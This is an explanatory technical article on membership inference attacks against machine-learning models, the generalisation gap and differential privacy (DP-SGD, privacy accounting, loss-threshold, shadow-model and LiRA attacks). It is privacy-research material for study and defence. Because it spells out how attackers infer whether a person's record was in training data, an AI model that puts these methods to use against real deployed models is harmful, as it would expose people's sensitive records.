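# The generalisation gap, differential privacy and membership leakage in deep learning

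## Generalisation gap, membership inference and differential privacy defined

A machine-learning model learns from example records, which in many applications describe people's diagnoses, purchases or movements. Membership inference means guessing from the trained model whether a given record was in its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure that limits how well anyone can make that guess. Both are closely related to the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model does on new records than on its training data.

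Suppose a hospital trains a classifier only on the records of patients with a certain disease, perhaps to work out drug doses, and puts it online. A user enters a record and gets back a prediction, with a probability for each possible answer. An insurer who holds one patient's record wants to know whether it was in the training data. If it was, the insurer can conclude that the patient has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), one of the first studies of the problem, gave this example.

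The classifier's accuracy on new patients matters to the insurer because models tend to be more accurate on their training data. Shokri and colleagues used a Google prediction service to train a classifier on 10,000 hospital stays from Texas to predict which of the 100 most frequent procedures was each patient's main one. Its accuracy was about 67% on patients in its training data and 52% on other patients. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a patient's record was in the training data. The researchers' attack used the probabilities attached to the prediction, which can strengthen that evidence. They tested the attack on equal numbers of training records and other records, and 66% of the records it labelled as training records were, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another of their models predicted income from census data and was almost as accurate on new people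 (84.2%) as on its training data (84.8%). When they attacked that model, 50.3% of the records labelled as training records were.

These percentages are averages over many records, and an individual patient may be at much higher risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* audited diagnostic models patient by patient and found that attacks on some patients nearly always succeeded, even where the overall success rate was close to chance.

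A model can also reveal things about a patient without leaking membership. Suppose training uncovers a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then use the correlation to draw conclusions about every person with the trait, including people whose records the hospital never held. Shokri and colleagues point out that developers can't prevent this if their model works on new people. They set out to measure instead the extra risk a person takes on by being in the training data.

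### Loss and the generalisation gap

A record is a pair $z=(x,y)$, where $x$ is the model's input (age, diagnosis and so on) and $y$ is the correct answer. The training data $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ are $n$ records drawn independently from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which represents the population. A training algorithm $A$ turns $S$ into a model $A_S$. A loss function $\ell(A_S,z)$ measures how badly the model does on one record. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Squared error is common for numerical predictions. Neural-network classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy, a smoother loss that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct answer.

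The generalisation gap of one trained model is its average loss on new records minus its average loss on its training data:

$$\mathrm{gap}(A_S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(A_S,z)]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(A_S,z_i).$$

Nobody can compute the first term exactly, because it is an average over the whole population. Developers estimate it using test data, which are records from the same population that were not used in training. The Texas classifier had an error rate of 48.3% on test data and 33.2% on training data, so its estimated gap is about 0.15. A large gap is called overfitting.

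The theorems mostly concern a different quantity. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, average the gap over all the training sets that the population might have supplied:

$$R_{\mathrm{gen}}=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n,\;z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(A_S,z)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n,\;z\sim S}\,[\ell(A_S,z)].$$

Here $z\sim S$ means a record picked at random from the training data. If the hospital's 10,000 patients happen to be unusually easy cases, the training loss is low and the gap of that one model looks large, for reasons that have little to do with how the algorithm treats its data. Averaging over many draws of the training set cancels the effects of easy and hard samples. $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$ therefore describes the algorithm, the population and the size of the training set, and the gap of the one model the hospital has published can lie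 well above or below this average.

### The membership game

Researchers measure leakage using a type of game from cryptography, played between an attacker and a challenger who trains the model. Yeom and colleagues define their version as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records from $\mathcal{D}$.
2. The challenger trains a model $A_S$ on it.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin, out of the attacker's sight.
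4. On heads the challenger picks a record at random from $S$, a member. On tails the challenger draws a fresh record from $\mathcal{D}$.
5. The attacker receives that record and access to the model, knows $n$ and $\mathcal{D}$, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The rules have a purpose. Before anyone looks at the model, a random member and a fresh record have exactly the same distribution, so the record alone tells the attacker nothing about the coin. Whatever success the attacker has beyond one half must come through the model. (A fresh record might by chance duplicate one in $S$, which puts perfect success very slightly out of reach. In realistic populations this hardly matters.)

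The attacker's true positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect inference scores 1.

Suppose two attackers each face 1,000 members and 1,000 fresh records, with these invented results:

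| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Members called members | 600 | 150 |
| Non-members called members | 450 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Membership advantage | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of "member" guesses that are right | 57% | 100% |

Both attackers have the same advantage, but most people would rather face A, because a patient whom A labels a member can plausibly deny it, while the 150 patients whom B identifies cannot. Some researchers therefore prefer to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the problem but keep advantage as their main measure, partly because it has a direct mathematical relation to differential privacy.

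Salem and colleagues also show that the risk being measured depends on who chooses the record in step 4. If the record is chosen at random, the game measures the risk to an average person. If the attacker may choose it, the game measures the worst case, because a sensible attacker picks an outlier, a record so unusual that the model would probably get it wrong unless it had been in the training data. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) includes a version with an even stronger attacker, who knows every training record except one and has two candidates for the missing record.

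Humphries and colleagues' main objection is to the independent draws in step 1. For example, a hospital's training data may come from its own region, while the non-members an attacker meets come from everywhere else. The attacker can then do well by recognising the region, without detecting any trace of the individual record. When they used a clustering algorithm to split datasets into members and non-members, they found cases of perfect membership inference, even against models trained with differential privacy. These results are consistent with differential privacy, which limits the effect of a single record but does not hide what a thousand related records have in common. Results from the standard game therefore apply to a real hospital only as far as its records resemble independent draws.

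### What ε and δ mean

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure on neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that are identical except for one record. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every set $E$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

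In the hospital's case, $S$ contains the patient's record and $S'$ replaces it with someone else's. Let $E$ be the event that the trained classifier gives the patient's true diagnosis a probability above 0.9, and suppose that training on $S'$ produces such a classifier 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, training on $S$ can produce one at most about 2.7% of the time, so an insurer who sees the high probability learns rather little. With $\varepsilon=8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, and the guarantee allows a rise from 1% to more than 99.9%.

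A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and at $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ the model cannot depend on the data at all. ε is usually called the privacy budget. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, reports that analysts typically keep ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, while deep learning practitioners usually accept any value up to 10.

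The δ allows for a small probability of failure. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of triggering an output that reveals it completely, so an attacker could expect to identify $\delta n$ people in a dataset of $n$. With 10,000 patients and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the expected number is 0.1. The standard advice is therefore to set δ far below $1/n$. Ponomareva and colleagues add that with the Gaussian noise used in deep learning, a somewhat larger ε holds when the stated one does not, so the guarantee weakens rather than failing completely.

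Papers use two definitions of "neighbouring" datasets, which makes their published privacy budgets harder to compare. Under replace-one, which Yeom and colleagues use, one record replaces another and the size of the dataset stays fixed, as in the membership game. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Consider a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. At the same ε, a replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong.

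The strength of a guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Patients often contribute several similar scans or visits, and a guarantee for each visit protects the patient much less. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case where one person contributes up to 20 examples. A budget of $\varepsilon=2$ with $\delta=10^{-24}$ per example becomes $\varepsilon=40$ with $\delta=4.7\times10^{-6}$ per person, which is close to no guarantee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued guidance on such questions in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

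### One step of DP-SGD, and the cost of many

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each of thousands of steps, the algorithm takes a small random batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and move the parameters a long way. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which modifies each step to limit this effect and is still the standard method.

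A step begins by including each of the $n$ records in the batch with probability $q=L/n$, where $L$ is the intended batch size. For each record in the batch the algorithm computes a separate gradient $g_i$ and clips it to a maximum length $C$:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}.$$

If $C=4$, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 4 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 3 stays as it is. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and updates the parameters $\theta$ with a step size $\eta$:

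$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\tilde g.$$

After clipping, removing one record changes the sum by at most $C$, and replacing one changes it by at most $2C$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every coordinate, so $\sigma$ sets the noise relative to the largest contribution any record can make. Each record's gradient must be clipped before averaging. Many developers clip the averaged gradient for reasons unrelated to privacy, but this does not usefully limit a single record's share of it.

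A small $C$ distorts the direction of the average gradient, and a large $C$ adds more noise. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of clinical uses, warns that the noise lowers accuracy, possibly more for underrepresented patient groups.

Each training step leaks a little information, and a procedure called a privacy accountant runs alongside training to bound the total. The simplest accountant adds up the ε of every step. This sum is a valid bound but a very loose one, because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. The noise sometimes makes the record's presence look more likely and sometimes less, and over many steps much of this cancels. Theorems that account for the cancellation give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

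Abadi and colleagues went further with what they called the moments accountant. It tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. This is a random quantity, since the outcome is random. For a range of values of λ, the accountant bounds $\alpha(\lambda)$, the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda\times\text{privacy loss}}$, at each step. These bounds simply add up over the steps, and at the end the total converts back into a guarantee through

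$$\delta=\min_\lambda\, e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

With $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. The reduction came entirely from a better proof, since the algorithm, the noise and the resulting network were the same in both cases.

Later accountants give tighter bounds on ε. For a million examples, batches of 5,000 and $\sigma=1$, Ponomareva and colleagues report that a newer method lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 after one pass through the data, but only from 4.95 to 4.62 after 100 passes. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that with fixed-size batches and replace-one neighbours, an improved moment-based accountant gives a tighter bound than the newer methods for some training settings. Most specialists had assumed that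 the newer methods would always do at least as well, because they keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

### Upper and lower limits on leakage

The ε that a privacy accountant returns is an upper limit. For a given δ, the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality across all neighbouring datasets is no larger than this value and could be much smaller. The proof covers only the algorithm it analyses, which often differs slightly from the one used in practice. Abadi and colleagues assumed independent random batches in their analysis but, for efficiency, shuffled the data and cut it into batches when they ran the code. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the same mismatch in many current implementations.

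Privacy audits use attacks to find lower limits on ε. If a researcher trains many models, some with a certain record and some with a replacement, and tells the two groups apart more reliably than any procedure with $\varepsilon=2$ would allow, then the true ε is above 2, subject to statistical uncertainty. A failed attack proves much less, since the procedure may be safe or the attack may be poor. If the accountant proves $\varepsilon\le8$ and the best attack shows $\varepsilon\ge0.5$, the true ε can be anywhere in between, and a better proof or a better attack could narrow the range. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) raises the possibility that a stronger analysis, perhaps with further assumptions, could cut the proved ε of DP-SGD by orders of magnitude.

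These definitions separate the hospital's problem into three questions. One is whether a generalisation gap causes leakage or only tends to accompany it. The answer may not be simple, because Shokri and colleagues found that, on shopping records, a model from Google's service leaked more than one from Amazon's, although the Amazon model had the larger gap (50 percentage points of accuracy against 34).

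Another question is whether differential privacy limits both the generalisation gap and the attacker's advantage, and at what values of ε. Abadi and colleagues saw little difference between training and test accuracy in their private networks. But ten years later, *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) describes the relationship between privacy and generalisation in deep networks trained with variants of DP-SGD as a persistent open problem.

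The stated privacy budget is an upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage may be lower. A hospital that reports $\varepsilon=8$ has proved only a very weak guarantee, and its patients would want to know whether the actual leakage is anywhere near that limit.

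## How an attacker turns a loss gap into a membership guess

A generalisation gap alone is enough to make membership inference possible. Yeom and colleagues proved this with a two-step attack that needs only the model's loss on the record being tested. The attack works for any loss function that never exceeds some constant $B$.

1. Query the model with the record's input and compute the loss $\ell(A_S,z)$.
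2. Answer "not a member" with probability $\ell(A_S,z)/B$, and "member" otherwise.

The attacker always accepts a record with zero loss, always rejects one with loss $B$, and tosses a weighted coin in between. Averaging over members gives the true positive rate, and averaging over fresh records gives the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{TPR}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim S}[\ell(A_S,z)]}{B},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(A_S,z)]}{B}.$$

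Subtracting the second from the first gives the membership advantage. The ones cancel, and what remains is the average gap divided by $B$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\frac{R_{\mathrm{gen}}}{B}.$$

For one published model, the same lines give that model's own gap divided by $B$.

A practical attacker would use a fixed loss cut-off instead of tossing a coin. The coin toss is equivalent to choosing a cut-off uniformly at random between 0 and $B$ and rejecting every record with a higher loss. The attacker's advantage, $R_{\mathrm{gen}}/B$, is therefore an average over all possible cut-offs, so at least one fixed cut-off must do as well or better.

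### The attack on a classifier

If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then $B=1$ and the attacker's guess is no longer random. The attacker calls a record a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly, and the advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls this the gap attack. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is one half plus half the gap.

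Suppose the hospital's classifier is right on 100% of its training records and 77% of new ones. The gap attack then has a true positive rate of 1.00, a false positive rate of 0.77 and an advantage of 0.23. Out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the insurer labels all 1,000 members and 770 non-members as members, so only about 57% of those labels are right. Because this model never misclassifies a training record, a wrong prediction proves that the patient was not in the training data. The insurer can therefore rule out 23% of non-members with certainty, but can't be certain that any patient is a member.

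Accusations become much less reliable when members are rare. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, derived the share of correct accusations (the precision) for any mix of candidates. If a fraction $q$ are members, and the model's training and test accuracies are $p_0$ and $p_1$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\,p_0}{q\,p_0+(1-q)\,p_1}.$$

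If 1% of the insurer's customers are in the hospital's data, precision falls to about 1.3%, although the advantage is still 0.23. Bentley and colleagues also proved which strategy is most accurate for an attacker who knows only $q$, the two accuracies and whether the model got the record right. When there are as many members as non-members, the gap attack is the most accurate. In this example, if members make up less than about 44% of the candidates, the most accurate strategy is to guess that none of them are members.

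### A threshold for Gaussian errors

Squared error has no upper limit, so the first attack does not apply. The gap also depends on the units. Recording a drug dose in micrograms instead of milligrams multiplies every squared error, and therefore the gap, by a million without changing the leakage. For squared error, Yeom and colleagues therefore measure overfitting by the ratio $r=\sigma_{\mathcal{D}}/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors on new records and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation on training records.

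They assume that both kinds of error follow Gaussian distributions centred on zero, and that the attacker knows both standard deviations, which developers sometimes publish. The training errors form the narrower and taller curve. Given an error $e$, the attacker picks whichever curve is higher at that point. Setting the two densities equal and solving for $e$ shows that they cross at $\pm e^*$, where

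$$e^*=\sigma_{\mathcal{D}}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}}.$$

The attacker calls a record a member if its error is smaller than $e^*$ in absolute value. The error function $\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a Gaussian quantity lies within $x$ standard deviations of its mean, so the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right).$$

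When errors on new data have twice the standard deviation of training errors, the cut-off is about $1.36\,\sigma_S$. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors within it, which gives an advantage of about 0.32. A ratio of 1.1 gives an advantage of only about 0.05. The advantage is zero when the two standard deviations are equal and approaches 1 as the ratio grows.

An attacker who knows only $\sigma_S$ can use it as the cut-off; $e^*$ approaches this value as $r$ approaches 1. At $r=2$, this choice reduces the advantage only slightly, to about 0.30. The advantage with this cut-off can never exceed 0.68, because 32% of Gaussian training errors lie beyond one standard deviation.

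Yeom and colleagues tested both versions on linear models and decision trees that predicted gene expression in rats' eyes, patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and film ratings. The measured advantage roughly matched the formula when the attacker knew both standard deviations, but was much higher than predicted when the attacker knew only $\sigma_S$. This was because the real training errors were more concentrated around zero than a Gaussian distribution would be, so a tighter cut-off worked better.

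A single cut-off treats all records alike, but training does not. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out the Gaussian case one record at a time, for linear regression on $n$ records with $p$ input variables. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, including a record in the training data shrinks the distribution of its squared error by the factor

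$$\left(\frac{n-p}{n-p+h}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ measures how unusual the record's inputs are and averages $p$ over the population. With $p=20$ and $n-p=1{,}000$, the loss on a typical record shrinks by about 4%. For a record whose $h$ is ten times the average, it shrinks by about 31%. Thresholding the loss is still the best test for any one record in this setting, but the right cut-off differs from record to record.

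### One query against a hundred shadow models

Yeom and colleagues tested a threshold on cross-entropy loss against neural networks, although this loss has no upper limit and its values are far from Gaussian. Their attacker queries the network once and guesses that the record is a member if its loss is below the average training loss, which developers often report.

Shokri and colleagues had recently published the benchmark attack, which treats membership inference as a separate machine-learning problem.

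1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data and trains a set of "shadow" models on them, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service as the target.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of others, and labels the resulting probabilities "in" or "out".
3. For each class, the attacker trains a classifier to tell "in" from "out".
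4. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and passes the probabilities to the classifier for that record's class.

Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for each of their photograph datasets and 50 for handwritten digits. An attacker can train shadow models without real data. For shopping records with 100 classes, the researchers built artificial records by querying the target model about 156 times per record and keeping inputs that it classified confidently. The attack's precision was 0.935 with shadow models trained on real records and 0.896 with those trained on artificial ones. But the artificial records missed some rare classes, and the share of members found fell from 99% to 53%.

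Yeom and colleagues compared the two attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They reported a true positive rate above 0.99 for both attacks, with these precisions:

| Dataset | Yeom and colleagues: one query | Shokri and colleagues: shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
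| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

Because the one-query attack found nearly every member, its precisions correspond to advantages of about 0.02, 0.56 and 0.86. The comparison is rough, because each group attacked networks it had trained itself or, for Shokri's MNIST result, one from Google's service. Still, with one query and one published number, an attacker could get much of what dozens of extra models would provide. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) later tested the two attacks side by side and found no overall winner. Shokri's attack was more precise on the Texas hospital data, and Yeom's did better on CIFAR-100.

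Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest, because neither is good at identifying members with confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, measured how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most about one non-member in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did badly on this test. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a random member had a lower loss than a random non-member 61% of the time, yet at very low false positive rates the loss attack found hardly more members than guessing would.

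A record may have a low loss because it was in the training data or because it is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to separate these two explanations. In the strongest form of the attack, the attacker trains many models with the record and many without it, then checks which group the target model resembles more closely on that record. At low false positive rates, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

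The loss attack can also be used to predict, with little computation, how well LiRA would do. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, ran LiRA against ten image-classification architectures on four datasets and looked for a predictor of its success that a developer could compute from the training and test losses alone. The best was the share of test records whose loss is so high that almost no training record matches it. It accounted for 94% of the variation in LiRA's success, against 68% for the gap between training and test accuracy. Dodd and colleagues explain that the members most exposed to LiRA are hard records that would have had a high loss if the developer had left them out. Training lowered their losses to the level of the easy records, so a loss threshold can't pick them out, but this left few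 high losses among the training records. The accuracy gap captures this imperfectly because it is only a difference of averages. For small language models, the training and test loss distributions had nearly the same shape, and a different summary of the loss attack predicted LiRA's success better. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss also closely tracks LiRA's success.

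### Losses without an upper limit

Yeom's Gaussian formula covers one kind of unbounded loss. No similar result can hold for every unbounded loss, because the gap may come entirely from rare, enormous losses. Suppose one new record in a million has a loss of a million, and every other record, new or old, has a loss of zero. The gap is 1, but an attacker who sees the loss has an advantage of only one in a million.

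Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, showed that a limit on how often large losses occur is enough. Suppose that for some number $s$ the probability of a loss of size $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-t^2/2s^2}$. Then for equal numbers of members and non-members, some attack has an advantage of at least

$$\frac{|R_{\mathrm{gen}}|}{2M}-2e^{-M^2/2s^2}\left(1+\frac{s^2}{M^2}\right),$$

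for any cut-off $M$ of at least $s\sqrt{2\ln 2}$. The proof splits the gap at $M$. Below the cut-off the loss is bounded, so a difference in averages forces a difference between the two loss distributions, and an attacker can exploit that. The second term allows for whatever part of the gap the larger losses could have produced. A higher $M$ shrinks this correction but also weakens the first term, so the best choice lies in between. With $s=1$ and a gap of 1, a cut-off near 3.1 guarantees an advantage of about 0.14.

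A companion theorem covers heavier tails, such as those of squared Gaussian errors. Del Grosso and colleagues checked it on a linear regression with 20 input variables, which was simple enough to estimate the best possible attacker's success rate. The guaranteed rate was well below this estimate, but both fell towards one half as the training set grew. For bounded losses, their theorem guarantees an advantage of $|R_{\mathrm{gen}}|/2B$, half of what Yeom's attack achieves when the loss runs from 0 to $B$, because they also allow losses down to $-B$. The absolute value covers the unusual case of a model that does worse on its training data than on new data, where the attacker reverses every answer.

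### A floor under leakage, with no ceiling

These results give a lower bound on membership leakage but no upper bound. If a classifier's accuracy gap is 0.15, as it was for the Texas hospital model, then some attacker has an advantage of at least 0.15. It follows that if no attacker can do better than 0.01, the accuracy gap is at most 0.01. The gap attack is nearly useless against a model with a gap of 0.01, but another attack may still succeed. Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can leak membership without overfitting, and *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) studies training records that remain vulnerable in networks that do not overfit.

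Rounding or hiding the probabilities a model returns, a defence developers have tried, does not remove this floor. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Supervised Learning via Generalization Gap* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2020) points out that the gap attack still works because it needs only the predicted label. An experiment by Shokri and colleagues is consistent with this. When they made a shopping model return only its top label, the accuracy of their attack fell from 92% to 66%. The model's test accuracy was 66%, and if its training accuracy was close to 100%, the gap attack would have been right about 67% of the time.

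The accuracy gap does not cap an attack's advantage, although some experiments suggest that it does. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the accuracy of most attacks rises with the gap. Li and colleagues proposed a numerical range. Across their image classifiers, the best attack they tried always had an advantage between one and two times the gap (converted here from their definition of advantage). The lower end follows from the gap attack, but the upper end is only an observation about the attacks and models they tested, and an older result had already exceeded it. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model with a gap of 0.34, trained on shopping records with 100 classes. Their attack's precision and true positive rate imply an advantage of about 0.92, well above twice the gap.

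Two of their other models had nearly the same gap, but the one with the slightly smaller gap leaked far more. One model sorted shoppers into 50 types and had a gap of 0.31. The other sorted people into 30 types by the places they had visited and had a gap of 0.33. By Bentley and colleagues' formula, the gap attack would have a precision of 59% against the shopper model and 60% against the location model. The shadow-model attack had a precision of 86% against the shopper model and 68% against the location model.

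## Why equal average losses do not rule out leakage

A model with no generalisation gap can still reveal exactly who was in its training data. Suppose the loss on a record is one minus the probability that a hospital's classifier gives to the correct diagnosis. On every training record that probability is 0.5, so every member has a loss of 0.5. On new patients the classifier always gives one diagnosis a probability of 1 and is right half the time, so half of the non-members have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.5 for both groups, so the gap is zero. But an insurer who sees each patient's loss can correctly separate all members from non-members by checking whether it is 0.5.

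Yeom's weighted coin toss has no advantage against this model. A cut-off between 0.5 and 1 accepts every member and half of the non-members, which gives an advantage of 0.5. A cut-off below 0.5 accepts no members and half of the non-members, which gives an advantage of −0.5. The coin toss averages over all cut-offs, so the two advantages cancel. The perfect attack accepts only losses in the middle, which no single cut-off can do.

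No real network behaves this neatly, but the example rules out any general theorem that a small gap means little leakage. The literature is sometimes unclear about this. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for instance, cites Yeom and colleagues as showing that membership advantage "can be bounded by the generalization gap". The theorem gives a lower bound, but readers could easily take this wording to mean an upper one.

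### The distributional generalisation gap

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, compared whole distributions instead of averages. Let $\pi(A_S,z)$ be whatever the attacker observes about the model and the record, such as the loss, the full list of probabilities or a gradient. Over random training sets, this observation has a distribution $\mu_1$ when $z$ is a random member and $\mu_0$ when $z$ is a fresh record. The distributional generalisation gap is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set $T$ of observations:

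$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_1,\mu_0)=\sup_T\,|\mu_1(T)-\mu_0(T)|.$$

In the opening example, a loss of exactly 0.5 has probability 1 for members and 0 for non-members, so the distance is 1. Here is a less extreme invented case, again with an average loss of 0.5 on both sides:

| Loss | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |

The largest difference is again at a loss of 0.5, and the distance is 0.30.

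Kulynych and colleagues proved that this distance equals the advantage of the best possible attacker who sees only $\pi$. One half of the proof starts from a fixed attack, in which the attacker answers "member" exactly when the observation is in some set $T$. The attack's true positive rate is $\mu_1(T)$ and its false positive rate is $\mu_0(T)$, so its advantage cannot exceed the distance. A randomised attack is a mixture of fixed ones, so it can't beat the best of them.

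It remains to show that some attacker reaches the limit. Write $f_1$ and $f_0$ for the probability densities of the observation $w$ for members and non-members. The challenger's coin is fair, so after seeing $w$ the attacker should answer "member" if $f_1(w)>f_0(w)$ and "not a member" otherwise. Statisticians call this the Bayes rule, and its error rate, the Bayes error $L^*$, is the lowest that any rule can achieve. The rule errs when the less likely explanation is the true one, so

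$$L^*=\frac12\int\min(f_1,f_0)\,dw=\frac12-\frac14\int|f_1-f_0|\,dw.$$

The second equality holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and each density integrates to 1. For the same reason, $f_1$ exceeds $f_0$ in some places by exactly as much in total as it falls short elsewhere. The total excess is the total variation distance, which makes $\int|f_1-f_0|\,dw$ twice that distance. Therefore

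$$L^*=\frac12-\frac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_1,\mu_0).$$

Advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so the best advantage is $1-2L^*$, which equals $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_1,\mu_0)$. In the table, the smaller entries of the three rows add up to 70%. The Bayes error is half of that, 35%, so the best advantage is 0.30.

If the insurer learns only whether the prediction is right or wrong, the ordinary gap measures leakage exactly. There are then two possible observations, and the error rate determines their distribution. The distance between the distributions for training and new records is the absolute difference between their error rates, so this attacker gains no membership information when the error rates are equal.

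### What the attacker can observe

Most attackers see more than this, and in the membership game they also know the record itself. Suppose a population contains ten equally common kinds of record, whose losses are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 when the developer leaves them out of training. Training on a record lowers its loss by 0.1. An attacker who sees only the loss learns about membership only when the loss is 0 (certainly a member) or 1.0 (certainly not), which gives an advantage of 0.1. If the attacker also knows the loss each kind of record has when left out, the advantage is 1. The generalisation gap is 0.1 in both cases. LiRA uses extra models to obtain this knowledge.

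The full list of probabilities can also reveal more than the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If a classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.7 for every patient, but spreads the other 0.3 evenly for members and puts it all on one alternative for non-members, the losses are identical but the probabilities reveal membership. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that attacks using different signals tend to identify different members, and suggests that the loss omits some useful detail.

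An attacker with a copy of the model can go further. *LeakBoost* (2026) considers one who has the parameters and can compute every layer's activations, the gradients and the loss for any input. Researchers have disagreed about whether this extra access matters. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) showed that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of the trained parameters, the best attack depends only on the loss. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this conclusion fails for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, where the best attack needs the parameters. Its attack uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters.

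Extra information can't hurt the best attacker, who can ignore it. Mathematically, processing an observation never increases the total variation distance. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures the distance on the record and the trained parameters together. If that distance is at most 0.05, no attacker can have an advantage above 0.05, whatever they compute from the model.

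### A training algorithm that plants membership

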